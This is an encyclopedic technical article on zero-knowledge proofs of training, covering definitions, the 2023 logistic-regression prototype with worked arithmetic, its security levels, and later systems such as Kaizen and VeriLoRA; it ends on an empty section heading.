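# Zero-knowledge proofs of training and their use for verifying AI training runs

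## What a zero-knowledge proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model was produced by running a declared training algorithm on a particular dataset. The person who checks the proof sees neither the model nor the data. Cryptographers have studied zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s, and general-purpose ones can in theory cover any computation, including training, but in practice they require far too much computation to be used for it. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined the zkPoT as a distinct concept and tried to reduce the computation it requires.

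Garg and colleagues' first example is a company whose model decides applications for loans or credit. Someone accuses the company of neglecting measures to keep its decisions fair, and it has to show how it trained the model. Garg and colleagues support this concern with evidence that Black homeowners typically pay higher interest rates than white homeowners, even when the Black homeowners have substantially higher incomes. But the lender cannot publish its training data, which are its customers' financial records, and it does not want to reveal its model to competitors.

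Normally, an auditor with full access would check the lender's claim. Policharla (2024), one of the paper's authors, notes in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that companies resist giving anyone such access, and that auditors have usually been for-profit firms paid by the companies they inspect. To be sure how a model was trained, an auditor also has to retrain it. A zkPoT would let the lender prove its claim to anyone without revealing its records.

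### Provers, verifiers and commitments

The lender here is the prover, the party that trained the model and makes the proof. The verifier is whoever checks the proof, such as a regulator, a court or a suspicious customer.

A textbook example shows how a proof can convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The prover has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. The verifier is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't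 know which one is red.

The proofs in this field are about a calculation. A function f and an output x are public, and the prover shows that it knows a secret input w for which f(w) = x. In a 2024 talk, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg and colleagues point out that f can be any function, including a training run.

A proof about a particular dataset has to identify that dataset without revealing it, which a cryptographic commitment makes possible. In one simple construction, the prover runs the data and a long random string through a hash function, which turns input of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that make a commitment useful. It is hiding, because the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data,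 and binding, because the prover cannot later pass off different data as the original. For example, a lender that committed to its training records last year cannot substitute altered records after it is accused.

### The definition

A zkPoT supports the claim that the prover has a dataset matching one public commitment and a model matching another, and that training on that dataset with the declared algorithm yields that model.

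Training usually involves chance, for instance in the order in which the algorithm meets the data. Garg and colleagues therefore write it as a function of two inputs, model = C(data, rand), where C is the public learning algorithm and rand stands for all the random choices. Once both inputs are fixed there is exactly one right model, and "trained correctly" has a precise meaning. Three procedures make up the scheme:

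- Commit(data, rand) produces σ, a commitment to the data and the random choices.
- Prove(data, rand) carries out the training and produces the model, a commitment σ′ to the model, and a proof π.
- Verify(σ, σ′, π) produces 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

Verify takes only the two commitments and the proof. The data and the model never reach it.

Correctness, one of the three guarantees the scheme must provide, means that an honest prover always succeeds. If σ, σ′ and π come from running the procedures as written, then Pr[Verify(σ, σ′, π) = 1] = 1.

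Soundness protects the verifier. Take any cheating prover with realistic computing power, and let it produce a model\*, a commitment σ\* and a proof π\* of its own choosing. Then

Pr[Verify(σ, σ\*, π\*) = 1 and model\* ≠ model] = negl(λ).

Here λ is a number that sets the level of security, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ as λ grows. Cheating is possible in principle, as it was with the balls, but the designers can make its chance of success as small as they like by increasing λ.

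Zero knowledge protects the prover. Formally, it requires a simulator, a program that has neither the data nor the model but still produces a triple that looks just like a real (σ, σ′, π). If one exists, the real triple leaks nothing, because the verifier could have made an equally good one alone.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), a proof system for models built from decision trees, uses a version of soundness that requires knowledge. Any prover whose proof passes must know a dataset and a model that fit the two commitments, which is a stronger claim than that they exist. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hash function SHA-256. There are more 257-bit inputs than outputs, so at least two inputs must share an output, and anyone can prove this without being able to name such a pair. A short fingerprint likewise matches a great many datasets in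 principle, so a proof that a matching dataset exists would establish little.

Garg and colleagues also require that, if training takes T steps of computation, the proof's size grows more slowly than T and the prover's work grows at most slightly faster than T (as T log T). The verifier's work may grow in proportion to T.

Some papers use the term more loosely. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies "proof of training" to a proof that a committed language model scores a stated value on some objective. This is a weaker claim and does not establish how the model was produced.

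### What the verifier sees

The verifier receives the two commitments, the proof and the training specification, which gives the algorithm, the model's architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the model) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses). The data, the final weights and all the intermediate states stay hidden. The random choices also stay hidden, unless the verifier supplies them itself to keep the prover from picking ones that work in its favor.

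Publishing the specification does no harm to a lender using a textbook method, but it may seriously harm a company whose training recipe is its main trade secret. Balan and colleagues count this among the method's limitations, because the recipe is in effect written into the proof or the checking procedure. They suggest that a regulator could check the proof privately and issue a certificate, but this brings back some of the trust in a third party that the proof was meant to replace.

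Hiding everything else also takes care. Melissaris and colleagues work with XGBoost, which prunes branches of a decision tree that do not improve it. A verifier who could see which branches had been pruned would learn the shape of the tree. Their protocol therefore fills the gaps with dummy branches and proves that each one sits where the algorithm would have pruned, without revealing where they are. They report that earlier proofs for tree models leaked this shape.

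### Why training is hard to prove

Proving inference, a single run of a finished model on one input, is already demanding, and proving training is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. Each step measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. The proof has to account for all of these operations, and each one takes far more computation to prove than to carry out.

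A second obstacle is that training uses fractions, while proof systems work in a finite field. Here, that means the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, for some large prime q, with results wrapping round to 0 when they reach q. The standard remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a real number a as the integer a · 2^m, where m is the number of binary digits kept after the point. With m = 4, 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36. Addition needs no correction. Multiplication gives 24 · 36 = 864, which is 3.375 scaled by 16 twice, so the last four binary digits must be dropped to leave 54, the correct code for 3.375. Dropping digits is not a field addition or multiplication, so a proof system that supports only those two operations has to build it out of many of them after every multiplication.

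A dishonest prover can also exploit wraparound. In a toy field with q = 101, 60 + 60 equals 19. Melissaris and colleagues describe how a prover could force such an overflow partway through the computation, so that a model that the declared training did not produce passes the checks. They prevent this with extra proofs that the intermediate values stay within range, and they argue that the weakness affects machine-learning proofs in general.

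Imitating ordinary floating-point arithmetic in a proof system would take a lot of computation. Melissaris and colleagues also point out that floating-point results vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so there is no single correct sequence of values for the verifier to check against. For these reasons, the proof usually covers a fixed-point version of the training. In their tests on breast-cancer, credit-default and forest-cover data, fixed-point XGBoost came within 1% of the accuracy of the standard version. A lender would have to deploy the fixed-point model, since that is the one the proof covers.

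Memory is another constraint. Many proof systems require the prover to finish the whole computation, keep every intermediate value, and load them all at once to produce the proof. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that used a system called Ligero++ on linear regression, one of the simplest models. It ran out of memory with a dataset of 2,000 points on a 64 GB machine.

### Short proofs or fast proving

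In 2023 there were two main candidates for the job, with opposite strengths.

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a very short proof that is quick to check. Many of these systems encode the computation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of modest degree agree at only a few points of a large field, so the verifier can check one random point and almost certainly catch a false claim without repeating the computation. Generating the proof is much slower for the prover, and Garg and colleagues put the overhead at a thousand times the training time or more.

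MPC-in-the-head builds on secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties jointly compute on secret shares of an input without any small group of them learning the input. The prover splits its secret into shares, simulates all the parties running the computation, and commits to each party's view, meaning everything that party held and received. The verifier then picks a few parties at random, and the prover opens their views. The verifier accepts if these views are consistent with each other and follow the protocol. The opened views reveal nothing about the secret, because the MPC protocol hides it from any group of that size.

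A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier opens parties that don't reveal the cheating. Garg and colleagues estimate the chance of this at roughly one divided by the number of ways to choose the opened parties. With 10 parties and 3 opened, the chance is 1 in 120, which is far too high. With 100 parties and 30 opened, it is about 1 in 3 × 10^25.

Proving this way is fast, partly because multiparty protocols have cheap methods for the trimming that fixed-point numbers need. The drawback is that the proof is at least as large as the computation it covers, which for training makes it nearly impossible to send. In their 2024 talk Garg and colleagues compared the two like this:

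| | zkSNARKs | MPC-in-the-head |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the proof | small | large |
| Checking the proof | fast | slow |
| Making the proof | slow | fast |
| Works without the whole computation in memory | no | yes |
| Works with small finite fields | no | yes |

They noted on their slides that the two "no" entries were already out of date, since newer zkSNARKs had begun to lift those restrictions. The trade-off between proving time and proof size was the harder problem. They argue that for training it makes sense to favour shorter proving time over smaller proofs, because training is already expensive and each model needs to be verified only once.

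### Where the guarantee stops

The definition of soundness above assumes that the commitment σ = Commit(data, rand) was made honestly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón et al., 2026) makes the same assumption and describes it as standard in the literature on proofs of training. These schemes do not defend against a prover that forges its dataset or picks whichever one suits it.

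The proof does not show that the lender's records are true, lawfully obtained, or complete, which is a large gap. The lender could delete the records of creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood, commit to the remaining records, and train on them exactly as declared. The proof would correctly pass, because the training itself was done correctly.

Further proofs about the same commitment can close part of the gap. If a trusted source signs the data, the prover can show that it knows valid signatures on everything it committed to, and Garg and colleagues expect this to take much less computation than proving the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a data policy, so the proof fails if someone swaps in a sample the policy forbids. Policharla also lists proofs that the training set has certain statistical properties, which is closer to what a fairness regulator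 would ask for.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, is the most concrete attempt to establish whose data a model used. In its example, a bank suspects that a fintech company trained a credit-scoring model on its customers' records, but cannot prove this without disclosing them. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training. The company later proves its training in the usual way, and an auditor checks each committed training sample against the bank's commitment without seeing either dataset. In tests on credit-card default data, the check caught every record taken from the bank and flagged none from elsewhere, at about 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per sample. However, the company commits to its data twice, column by column for the training proof and row by row for the membership check, and the protocol assumes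 without checking that both commitments hold the same data. A company willing to steal records might well put different data in each, so the result is promising but not yet reliable enough to use in court.

Signatures also have a practical weakness. A signed photograph has to be decompressed, resized and converted to numbers before a model can train on it, and the signature no longer matches the result. Balan and colleagues found few proofs that cover these steps.

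They also point out that a proof of training confirms that a properly trained model exists, but doesn't show a customer that this model, and not a cheaper or harsher one, turned down her application. Showing this requires a second proof, of inference, tied to the same commitment σ′. The two proofs often use systems that round numbers differently, so linking them takes additional work.

A zkPoT certifies that the lender ran the declared algorithm faithfully, even if that algorithm produces biased decisions from accurate records. The regulator still has to judge whether the algorithm is fair. Policharla notes that leaving gender and race out of the data is not enough to ensure fairness, because income, age, location and number of dependents together often reveal them.

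### The earlier idea of proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) came two years before the zkPoT and has a similar name, but it was meant for resolving ownership disputes. If two parties claim the same model, the one who trained it should be able to show that it spent the computing effort, and faking that evidence should take a thief at least as much effort as training the model.

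In their method, the trainer keeps a log of the model's weights, saved at regular intervals, and of the data used in each step. The verifier picks stretches of the log, by default those with the largest updates in each pass through the data, repeats the training there, and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The method needs no finite field and no change to the training beyond the logging, so it suits large neural networks far better than cryptographic proofs did. But the verifier has to receive the intermediate weights and the data for every stretch it repeats, so the lender could not use the method without showing customer records to the people it wants to keep them from.

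Garg and colleagues also require that no feasible amount of work can produce an accepted proof for the wrong model, rather than considering how long a cheat would have to work. Proof-of-learning has no such guarantee, and its acceptance of "close enough" results turned out to be a weak point. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the method's inventors, built fake logs that passed verification under a range of settings, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how optimisation in deep learning works.

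## The 2023 prototype for logistic regression

Alongside their definition, Garg and colleagues built a prototype for logistic regression, a simple method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A lender could use it to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Each feature is a number on record about the applicant, such as income or existing debt, and the model has one weight for each. The lender multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

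### The training rule

Training starts from public initial weights w_0 and goes through the records in batches of B. Batch j changes the weights as follows:

w_j = w_{j−1} − (a/B) · X_jᵀ (f(X_j w_{j−1}) − y_j)

X_j is a table with one row per record and one column per feature, y_j lists the true outcomes (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted), and a is the learning rate. The product X_j w_{j−1} gives each applicant's total, and the activation function f turns the totals into predictions. Subtracting y_j from the predictions gives the errors, and multiplying the errors by X_jᵀ, which is X_j with rows and columns swapped, gives the direction in which each weight should move.

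The usual choice for f is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), but exponentials take a lot of work in a multiparty protocol. Garg and colleagues replace the curve with three straight pieces:

- f(x) = 0 when x < −1/2
- f(x) = x + 1/2 when −1/2 ≤ x < 1/2
- f(x) = 1 when x ≥ 1/2

The replacement only roughly fits the sigmoid. At x = 1/2, the sigmoid gives 0.62 and the replacement gives 1. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar substitutions did little harm to accuracy, but their own benchmarks cover only time and size.

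### Sharing the data among virtual parties

The protocol uses MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover simulates many parties and the verifier inspects a random few. It also uses methods from zkSNARKs to shrink the proof. The prover first splits the training data into shares.

In ordinary (Shamir) secret sharing, the prover picks a random polynomial whose value at an agreed point is the secret number, and gives each party the polynomial's value at a different point. If the polynomial has degree t, any t + 1 parties can recover the secret together, while t parties learn nothing about it. Packed secret sharing puts several secrets on one polynomial, at several agreed points. The prototype has 512 parties and packs 64 numbers into each polynomial, with t at about 128. Packing reduces privacy, because the verifier can now look at only 128 − 64 = 64 parties without learning anything about the data.

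In return, one operation on the shares acts on 64 numbers at once. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own two shares, without sending a message. Each party can multiply its shares the same way, but this doubles the polynomial's degree. One party, the leader, then has to collect the shares, reconstruct the result with a random mask added to hide it, and hand out fresh shares of the original degree. The parties can add up any number of products before this step, so computing an applicant's total takes no more messages with 1,024 features than with 10.

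The training rule uses both X_j and its transpose, so the prover shares each batch twice, once packed along the rows and once along the columns. It must then prove that both versions hold the same data. To check that a matrix Q is the transpose of P, the verifier picks random vectors u and v and tests whether u P vᵀ equals v Q uᵀ. If Q is not the transpose of P, the two results almost certainly differ.

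### Simulating the training

The prover now runs the training rule inside the simulation, batch by batch. The multiparty protocol assumes a trusted dealer who gives the parties shares of random masks. Here the prover is the dealer, so it has to prove that it dealt honestly. For example, it must show that each mask lies in a set range. To do this, it commits to the mask's binary digits, then proves that every digit x satisfies x² − x = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits are the binary form of the mask.

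The parties need the masks mainly for truncation, which drops surplus digits after a fixed-point multiplication. Suppose the numbers keep 4 binary digits after the point, and a feature of 1.5 is multiplied by a weight of 1.0625. The stored integers are 24 and 17, and their product is 408. To return to the right scale, the parties must divide by 16, which gives 25.5, so the stored result must be 25 or 26.

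No party may see 408, since it depends on a customer's data. The parties therefore hold shares of a random mask, here 1605, and of its remainder on division by 16, which is 5. They proceed as follows:

1. They add the mask to the product and reveal only the sum, 408 + 1605 = 2013.
2. Everyone computes the remainder of 2013 on division by 16, which is 13.
3. Working on their shares, the parties compute 408 + 5 − 13 = 400, which is an exact multiple of 16.
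4. They divide by 16 and hold shares of 25.

With a mask of 1610, whose remainder is 10, the revealed sum is 2018 and its remainder is 2. The parties then compute 408 + 10 − 2 = 416, and the result is 26. Half of the mask's 16 possible remainders lead to 25 and half to 26, so the rounding is correct on average. In the real protocol, the mask is far larger than the number it hides, and the parties first add a constant to keep that number positive.

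Two honest runs on the same records can therefore produce different weights. In the largest test that Garg and colleagues ran, the protocol rounds once for every record and once for every feature in every batch, more than half a million times. A lender who could choose the masks afterwards could nudge the model slightly each time. The prover therefore commits to the data, the masks and the order in which it shuffles the records, so that only one model counts as correct.

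The activation function needs comparisons, such as whether a total is below −1/2, and the parties can use truncation for these too. They add a large power of two to the difference between the two numbers, then cut away everything except the top digit, which gives the sign of the difference. Random rounding could make this result wrong, so the prover picks the low part of the mask to make the low digits of the revealed number all ones, which rules out a carry. The verifier checks that these digits are all ones.

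### Opening the views

When the simulated training ends, the prover commits to the 512 parties' views, and the verifier checks the leader's view and 63 others chosen at random. The prover also proves that the parties' shares of the final weights agree with the public commitment to the model.

Garg and colleagues leave the data shares out of the opened views, because including them would make the proof twice the size of the dataset. Each party holds one share for every 64 numbers in the dataset, so 64 parties together hold as many shares as there are numbers, and the prover shares the data twice. The prover instead commits to the shares separately, as polynomials. A polynomial commitment fixes a polynomial with a short fingerprint, and the prover can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses.

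The verifier still has to know that each opened party multiplied its hidden data shares by the weights correctly. This comes down to checking a long sum of products, which a sumcheck proof can do briefly. The prover encodes the terms of the sum as the values of a polynomial p at s special points, the solutions of x^s = 1. These values add up to γ exactly when polynomials Q₁ and Q₂ exist, with Q₁ of degree at most s − 2, such that

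p(x) = γ/s + x · Q₁(x) + (x^s − 1) · Q₂(x).

For a small example, take s = 2, so the points are 1 and −1, and let p(x) = 3 + 2x + 5x². The values at these points are 10 and 6, which sum to 16. The equation holds with Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 5, since 8 + 2x + 5(x² − 1) equals p(x). If the prover claimed a sum of 18, no choice of Q₁ and Q₂ would satisfy the equation.

The prover commits to Q₁ and Q₂, and the verifier tests the equation at a single random point, where a false equation almost certainly fails. The prover first blends p with a random polynomial so that the value at that point leaks nothing. It also combines the sums from all the batches into one, weighting each batch by a different power of a random number. For each opened party, one sumcheck then covers every multiplication by X_j in the run, and a second covers every multiplication by X_jᵀ.

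### What the test measured

Garg and colleagues wrote the prototype in Rust and ran it on one thread of a cloud machine with 512 GB of memory. Their largest test used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB of data, and made one pass through the records in 256 batches of 1,024. They divided the work into an offline phase, data checks and an online phase. The offline phase prepares the random masks and needs neither the data nor the model, the data checks cover the sharing of the data, and the online phase covers the training.

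| Phase | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | not implemented | not implemented | under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

The same training takes about 1 second with ordinary floating-point numbers. The data checks and the online phase together take 4,208 seconds, so the proving overhead is about 4,200 times. Garg and colleagues also compare the proof with training in the 128-bit finite field that the protocol requires. That training takes about 11.5 seconds, which gives an overhead of 366 times. They timed it without the activation function or the truncation steps, so a complete training run in the field would take longer and the overhead would be somewhat lower.

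Both ratios exclude the offline phase. Its proving time is unknown, but Garg and colleagues expect it to take a lot of computation. They point out that a prover could do this work on idle machines before any data arrives. Doing so wouldn't reduce the total computation.

Even without the offline phase, the factor of 4,200 exceeds the thousandfold minimum they give for zkSNARKs. Only the online phase, at 518, is below it. They reply that the fastest zero-knowledge proof of inference they knew of, a zkSNARK built for that one task, was already about 1,500 times slower than inference, and that general-purpose zkSNARKs are much slower still. The prototype also handled 131 times as many records as the 2,000-point linear regression that had exhausted a 64 GB machine, though it had eight times the memory.

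The data checks take 88% of the measured time. They don't depend on the model, so a lender training a second model on the same records could reuse them. But Garg and colleagues timed the checks with batches of 256, while the online proof size is for batches of 1,024. With batches of 256 throughout, their detailed measurements add up to about 694 seconds and 321 MB for the online phase. The total proving time hardly changes, but the online proof is over 60% larger than with batches of 1,024.

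### Proof size and memory

Garg and colleagues state that the size of the proof depends on the number of records and not on the number of features. Their own measurements don't quite bear this out. With batches of 1,024, the main part of the online proof grows from 623 KB per batch at 128 features to 765 KB at 1,024 features. With batches of 128 it grows from 96 KB to 238 KB. All sixteen sizes that they report fit a simple formula, with B as the batch size and D as the number of features:

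size per batch ≈ 0.59 KB · B + 0.16 KB · D

The second term arises because the parties broadcast the new weights in masked form after every batch, and there is one weight per feature. The claim therefore holds only if the batch size grows with the number of features. In practice the second term is small, at about 1% of the size of the data with batches of 1,024.

The number of passes through the data matters more, because each pass adds a new set of batches to the proof. Logistic regression often takes several passes, and ten over the test data would produce nearly 2 GB of online proof. Garg and colleagues describe the whole proof, at under 350 MB, as less than 10% of the 4 GB dataset. That dataset size matches 16 bytes per number, the size of an element of the 128-bit field. Stored as ordinary 64-bit numbers, the same data would take 2 GB, and the proof would be about a sixth of that.

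Garg and colleagues claim low memory use as one of their design's main advantages over zkSNARKs. The design allows this because the prover can process the simulation piece by piece and split the large polynomials into smaller ones, though this makes the proof slightly longer. The prototype does not work this way, which is why it ran on a machine with 512 GB of memory. They call this an artifact of the implementation and expect that a version that streams its data would run on a laptop, but they did not build one.

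### The security level

Garg and colleagues report 115 bits of security for their polynomial commitments, meaning a cheating prover should need around 2^115 attempts. The commitments use FRI, a method that needs only hash functions. The prover writes out each polynomial's values at twice as many points as are needed to determine it, a form of redundancy called a Reed–Solomon code, and the verifier inspects 95 random positions. Before each attempt, the prover must solve a puzzle that takes about 2^20 hash computations. If each inspected position adds one bit of security, the total is 95 + 20 = 115.

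One bit per position means that each inspection exposes a forgery half the time. This was a conjecture when Garg and colleagues published. The proven rate was about 29%, or half a bit per position. A later version of Winterfell, the Facebook library that the prototype extends, includes formulas for both conjectured and proven security. With the prototype's settings, the formula for proven security gives at most 67 bits.

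*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) proved that the conjecture is false in its strongest form, which is the form needed for a full bit per position. *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) explains that this ruled out some settings and left a wide range neither proven nor refuted. Moving to the nearest unresolved settings adds 2–3% to the size of a proof, while moving to proven ones roughly doubles the size and barely affects proving time.

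Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, has since proved strong results for sufficiently long codes over prime fields, the kind of field the prototype uses. Such results do not by themselves give a particular system's security level in bits. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* described proven bounds as still short of what researchers believe to be true. The prototype's real security level may well be above 67 bits, but the original argument for 115 bits no longer works.

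Inspecting more positions would not be enough to restore the prototype's security. In one of Winterfell's tests, 85 inspections with more redundancy give 67 bits of proven security over a 128-bit field and 128 bits over a 192-bit field. By the formulas used in that test, the prototype would also need a larger field for the verifier's random challenges.

The number of simulated parties sets a separate, lower limit on security. Garg and colleagues prove that a cheating prover escapes detection in that part of the protocol with a probability of about 2^(−n/8) for n parties, which is 2^−64 for 512. This is far higher than one over the number of possible choices of 64 parties, because a cheat can survive many of those choices. The probability is low enough if the verifier makes the random choice live. It offers less protection if the prover derives the choice from a hash of its own commitments,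 as it must for a proof that anyone can check later, because the prover can then retry in private until it gets a lucky choice. A well-funded attacker could attempt 2^64 hashes. By the same formula, 1,024 parties would reduce the chance to 2^−128, or 128 bits, which is the level that standards bodies recommend according to Kadianakis (2025), *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*.

### The case for neural networks

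Garg and colleagues argue that a proof for logistic regression is already useful. Developers often use a large pretrained model to turn images or text into features, then train a small model on those features. The prototype's method could prove this last step if the owner of the large model signs the features it produces.

They also argue that the method can extend to neural networks, which share two properties with logistic regression that the method relies on. First, apart from the activation function, training consists of additions and matrix multiplications. Packed shares handle these operations with few messages, and sumcheck proofs can verify them all together. Second, a piecewise linear function can replace the activation function without much loss of accuracy. Their main example is convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

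They did not work out the protocol for such a network or test one. They expect larger models to need further improvements to both the algorithm and the software, since training them takes a long time even without a proof. They also hope to replace the 128-bit field with a 64-bit one, which would make proving faster and the proof smaller. Truncation makes this difficult because the field must have room for masks much larger than the numbers they hide. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a proof of training designed for networks with many layers.

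## Proofs for neural networks and language models

Kaizen, like the 2023 prototype, is a process proof, which shows that the developer carried out the training steps as declared. A result proof shows only that the finished model has some stated property, regardless of how it was trained. Process proofs are much harder for neural networks than for logistic regression, because each step passes through many layers and a run can take many thousands of steps.

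### How Kaizen proves a long run

Each training step begins with a forward pass, where the network processes a batch of examples layer by layer. A backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first, computing how much each weight contributed to the errors, and the algorithm adjusts the weights. Both passes consist mainly of matrix multiplications, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. Kaizen proves these sums with a form of sumcheck that halves the problem in each round.

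Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 4 and 7 and claims that they add up to 19. The prover treats them as the values f(0,0), f(0,1), f(1,0) and f(1,1) of a function f, and extends f to other inputs by linear interpolation in each variable.

1. The prover adds up each half, which gives 8 and 11, and sends the line through these values, 8 + 3x. The verifier checks that 8 + 11 = 19.
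2. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 4, where the line gives 20. Extending the original numbers to the same point leaves the prover with two numbers instead of four, 3 + 4 · 1 = 7 and 5 + 4 · 2 = 13.
3. The prover must now show that these add up to 20. It sends the line 7 + 6y, and the verifier picks y = 3, which gives 25.
4. The prover opens its commitment at the point (4, 3), and the verifier checks that the value there is 25.

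A prover who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a false line in the first round. That line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the random point, and the verifier would catch the error at the final opening. Checking the sum of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the lines.

The proof links the layers by working backwards. Checking a layer's output reduces to checking a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output.

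In Kaizen, each new proof covers the latest training step and also confirms that the proof of all earlier steps was valid. The verifier therefore checks a single proof instead of a separate one for each step, of which there might be thousands. The prover always has a proof of the whole run so far and doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. The size of the proof and the time to check it don't depend on the number of steps.

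*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters (adjustable weights), in batches of 16. The February 2024 version reported 22 minutes of proving time per step and a 1.36 MB proof that took 103 milliseconds to check. For the version published later that year, *zkLLMPoT* lists about 15 minutes per step, 1.63 MB and 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, one pass through 50,000 images is 3,125 steps, which would take about a month to prove.

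*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) presents a similar system for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. The proof has to follow the errors back through every position in the sequence. To combine the steps, SUMMER uses Merkle trees, which hash fingerprints together in pairs until only one is left. For a network with 12 million parameters, proving takes 70.1 seconds per step, and the verifier checks the 165 KB proof in 20 milliseconds.

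### Why the figures are hard to compare

Comparisons of these systems' reported speeds mean little. SUMMER looks about 13 times faster than Kaizen on a slightly larger network. But the older *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reported less than one second per step for an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64, which would make it roughly 900 times faster than Kaizen, with four times as many examples in each step.

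Part of the difference comes from the networks. VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its parameter count is a poor measure of how much computation a training step takes. zkDL also runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and doesn't keep the proof the same size regardless of the run's length.

It gains speed from how it handles ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For each input z, the prover commits to its absolute value a and a sign bit s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Then z = (2s − 1) · a, and the output is s · a. For example, if z = −3, then a is 3 and s is 0, so the formulas give −3 and 0. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the same s. Because the prover has committed to the values between layers, it doesn't have to prove the layers in order, and it can combine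 similar calculations from many layers and steps into one proof. The proof still grows with the number of steps, but less than proportionally.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that published performance figures for these proofs are not directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels, number formats and input lengths also differ.

### Fine-tuning language models

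*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied process proofs to language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The system covers fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular task. LoRA does this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small adapter, made of two thin matrices whose product is added to the original weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, for example, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

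The work of proving falls by less than one might expect from these numbers. The adapter's updates depend on errors propagated through the whole model, so the proof has to cover the full forward and backward passes as well as the update.

Sumchecks handle the matrix multiplications. Functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, are harder to express with additions and multiplications, so the prover shows instead that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Take a simple table with the entries 1, 4 and 9, and suppose the prover's secret values are 4, 4 and 9. The prover commits to how often it uses each entry, here 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier then picks a random number β, and the prover shows that

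Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ),

where the sᵢ are the secret values, the tⱼ are the table entries and the mⱼ are the counts. With β = 1, both sides equal 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 1/2. If one of the secret values were 5, which is not in the table, the two sides would almost certainly differ, because the prover has to commit to the counts before it learns β. For a function, another random number merges each input and output into one value, and the same test applies.

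Softmax inputs need far more precision than one lookup table can hold. Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits and use a table of 65,536 entries for each digit. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials of its terms.

On one A100 data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, VeriLoRA took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 249 seconds for one of the 13-billion-parameter models to prove a step with a single training example. Checking took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. The prover must also commit to the original weights, which took 156 to 554 seconds, but it can reuse that commitment because those weights don't change. VeriLoRA makes new proofs for every step and does not merge them, so 1,000 steps on the slowest model would take about 69 hours to prove and an hour to check at these speeds.

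Liao and colleagues put the overhead at about 1,000 times the ordinary training step, but this figure is rough. Their timings for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 seconds with one, give a factor of 137. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model and found factors of 5,000 for an input of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and 11,100 for 2,048 tokens. Both factors are probably too high. The second implies that an ordinary step takes about 0.02 seconds, but by Xia and colleagues' estimate, the forward pass alone requires about 10^13 multiplications and as many additions, which would take an A100 at least 0.06 seconds at peak speed.

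### Where the time and memory go

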